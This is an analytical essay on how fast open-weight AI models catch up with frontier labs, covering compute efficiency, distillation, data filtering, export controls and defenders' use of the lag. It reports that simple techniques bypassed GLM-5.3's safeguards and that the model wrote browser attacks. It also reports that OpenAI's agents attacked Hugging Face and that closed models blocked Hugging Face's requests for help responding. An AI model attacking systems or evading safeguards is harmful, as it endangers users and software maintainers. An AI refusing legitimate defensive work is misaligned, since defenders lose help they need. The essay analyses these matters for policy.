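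Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, using a version of the ECI for hacking. GLM-5.3 may have caught up sooner in writing browser attacks than in hacking generally. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because GLM-5.3 is a free competitor to its models.

There is much less evidence for biology. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on both biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That is roughly the general lag, so this finding is no reason to expect biological knowledge to spread more slowly.

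### Old abilities get cheaper

Other developers catch up partly because training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute every year, as researchers find better designs, training methods and data. Estimates of how quickly the required compute falls differ widely because they measure different things.

- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how much less compute a model needed to predict text equally well. Their result was about three times less each year.
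- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on many benchmarks instead of loss and got about six times.
- Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compared the first model to reach a level with later models that reached it using much less compute. The estimates ranged from 16 to 60 times.

Suppose that a leader trains a model with compute C_L, and a follower can afford only C_F. If the compute needed for that level of ability falls by a factor of r each year, the follower can match the model after t years, where

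C_F × r^t = C_L, so t = ln(C_L / C_F) / ln r

If r = 3, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. The table gives the wait in years for each estimate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower has 1/10 of the compute | Follower has 1/100 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 |

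The calculation assumes that the follower's compute stays the same. If it doubles every year while efficiency triples, the follower's effective compute grows sixfold a year, and the follower that starts with a hundredth of the compute needs 2.6 years instead of 4.2.

The lower estimates don't fit the measured lags. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three or six each year, a follower with a tenth of the compute should need more than a year to catch up, but open models are only about three to eight months behind.

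Individual models show the same mismatch. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 150.0 on the ECI. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh as many. If the compute needed to reach a given score fell sixfold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of only 2.3 in that time. The GPT-5 compute figure is speculative and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower, but the gap between a factor of 2.3 and a factor of about 11 is large.

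Scher's higher estimates fit better, partly because they count everything that makes catching up cheaper, including help from the leader. A follower knows that an ability is possible and often roughly how the leader achieved it. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several companies built their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, since leaders copy followers too. Followers also need time to test an idea and run the training.

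### Learning from the leader's answers

A follower can also train on the leader's outputs. Lee and colleagues used distillation to make a student model that lacked some of its teacher's knowledge, but companies mostly use it to transfer abilities from one model to another. A rival can't see a closed model's probabilities for every token, so it sends the model many questions and fine-tunes its own model on the written answers.

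In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google has made similar complaints, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress comes from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Evidence of large-scale querying would not by itself show how much distillation contributed to their progress.

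Distillation doesn't need an enormous amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. How much a model gains depends on the subject. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on answers from R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, the Qwen models became nearly as good as R1 at mathematics but not at graduate-level science questions.

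| Model | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Across a broad range of abilities, distillation might let a follower reach the same level with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. There is little evidence for this estimate. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers had changed other things besides adding distillation. A follower still needs its own reinforcement learning, because a model can't learn all of its reasoning from another model's finished answers.

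A student model can learn only from what its teacher writes, so access controls on a closed model may also slow the spread of a dangerous skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If a teacher refuses to write attacks, its students have few to imitate, though they can still learn from its answers about ordinary programming. This is only a hypothesis, and GLM-5.3's results a month later suggest that a developer can overcome the problem.

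Companies have tried to make distillation harder by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October. None of this would help against theft of the weights, which would immediately give the thief the abilities of the leader's model.

In late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that 235 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter against restricting open models. A ban on business use would reduce Chinese developers' income, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading the weights.

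### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that leading developers need not lose their advantage as AI capabilities become cheaper to copy. Greater compute efficiency has an access effect, which is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given ability, and a performance effect, which is that every developer can train a better model with the compute it already has. The largest developers can use the performance effect to reach new abilities first.

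Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 1, and efficiency improves sixfold each year for both. After a year, their effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for efficiency gains, is 600 for the leader and 6 for the follower. After 2.6 years, the follower reaches 100 and can train a model that only the leader could train at the start. By then the leader has 10,000, so the follower is still behind by a factor of 100.

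So a company can stay in the lead for years even if others soon match each of its new abilities. The size of the lead may matter most for commercial competition, but the risk of misuse depends on when an ability first becomes dangerous and who can get a model that has it. An attacker who needs help with a particular virus or software flaw doesn't need the best model. Once an open model is good enough for the attack, the attacker can keep using it even as the leading models improve.

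The gap can narrow or widen, depending on which effects are stronger. Distillation narrows it by helping followers but not the leader. Some new methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, widen it because they save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Leaders can also run more of the best AI systems to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described these gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to grow within a few years.

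### When another developer leaves the subject in

Even a perfect filter delays open access to a dangerous ability only until another open-weight developer reaches the same general level without filtering. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes good enough at virology to be dangerous. In May, an open-weight developer reaches the same general level but has completely and permanently removed virology from its model. In August, a second open-weight developer reaches that level and has removed nothing. The first open-weight developer's filtering has delayed open access to the ability by three months.

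A developer's lead may be short. Raschka's figures put the leading Chinese and American open models about three months apart, and another developer could be closer behind. For example, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November, but anyone who found those skills too limited could have tried GLM-5.3, which was already available to download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests.

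Developers who want to leave a subject such as virology out of a model's training data are also at a disadvantage, because including it takes no effort. Omission protects people for long only if every developer at that level of capability chooses it. Controls on new pathogen data would in principle avoid this problem, because developers without access to the data couldn't train on it even if they wanted to.

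Filtering can still be worth doing. If no comparable open model has the knowledge, a developer that filters it out of its own open model avoids being the first to spread it. Some developer also has to filter first for filtering to become a shared standard. But a developer should compare its filtered model with models people can already download, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and not only with its own unfiltered version.

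### What could lengthen the delay

Limiting followers' compute would slow them most directly. American export controls already restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented such chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Department of Commerce had tightened its rules on these rentals by November 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI postponed releases because it had less access to chips, and suggests that Chinese models' lag of three to six months could grow to as much as nine. The longer lag is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights were released in November 2026. Chinese developers can also switch suppliers, as DeepSeek is trying to do by moving to Huawei's chips.

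A nine-month lag would not be unusual by past standards. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag varies widely depending on when each side releases a model.

A leader can also keep its strongest model from the public, which prevents rivals from training their own models on its outputs and may hide how well a new method works. But this also keeps the model from legitimate users and gives up income that pays for the leader's compute.

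Open-weight developers could delay publishing their weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to find some serious problems but adds little to a lag of several months. According to @IT's summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, and the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business. Some developers may stop publishing weights altogether. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of their successor, Muse Spark. If the strongest open developers did the same, the measured lag of open-weight models would grow even if those companies' closed models kept improving.

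### What defenders can do with a few months

Delay is most useful when someone can use it to remove the danger. For example, once a software company learns of a flaw and fixes it, attackers can no longer use a model to exploit that flaw on updated computers. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

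Anthropic tried to use that time through Project Glasswing. Just Security reports that 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations were to get Mythos Preview, along with $100 million in usage credits. By September they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That number overstates the benefit, because finding a flaw protects nobody until developers have fixed it and users have installed the update. But the project clearly achieved something before GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later.

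Security fixes can help attackers until users install them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 that GLM-5.3 used fixes Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users to write working attacks on six versions of the browser. The attacks cost about $1,000 apiece, and each needed only one click from the victim. Defenders therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, as well as find flaws early.

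Critics argue that restricting American models doesn't slow the spread of an ability unless there is also a plan for when rivals build open alternatives. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports this argument from the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who worked on American export controls. SecureWorld also claims that GLM-5.2 had already matched Mythos in June. That claim is hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Still, the critics were right that an alternative was coming soon, and their point about planning applies however long the lag is.

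Restrictions also keep some defenders from getting help. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked closed models to help it respond, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to @IT. Z.ai uses this kind of case to argue that everyone who maintains software should have tools as strong as Mythos, and it has offered to audit selected open-source projects, Baptista and Chen report. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies in The Next Web that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

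His argument supports giving defenders a head start, but it also suggests that a few months may be too short for the organisations that need it most. A browser company with its own security team can fix hundreds of flaws in that time. A hospital may rely on old equipment that nobody updates, and a small open-source project may have one volunteer to read all the reports.

The same delay helps less in biology, because it usually takes years to develop and test a vaccine or build up stocks of protective equipment. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening of customers sooner. A lag of four to eight months would help with the slower defences only if governments had started on them well before the first dangerous model appeared.
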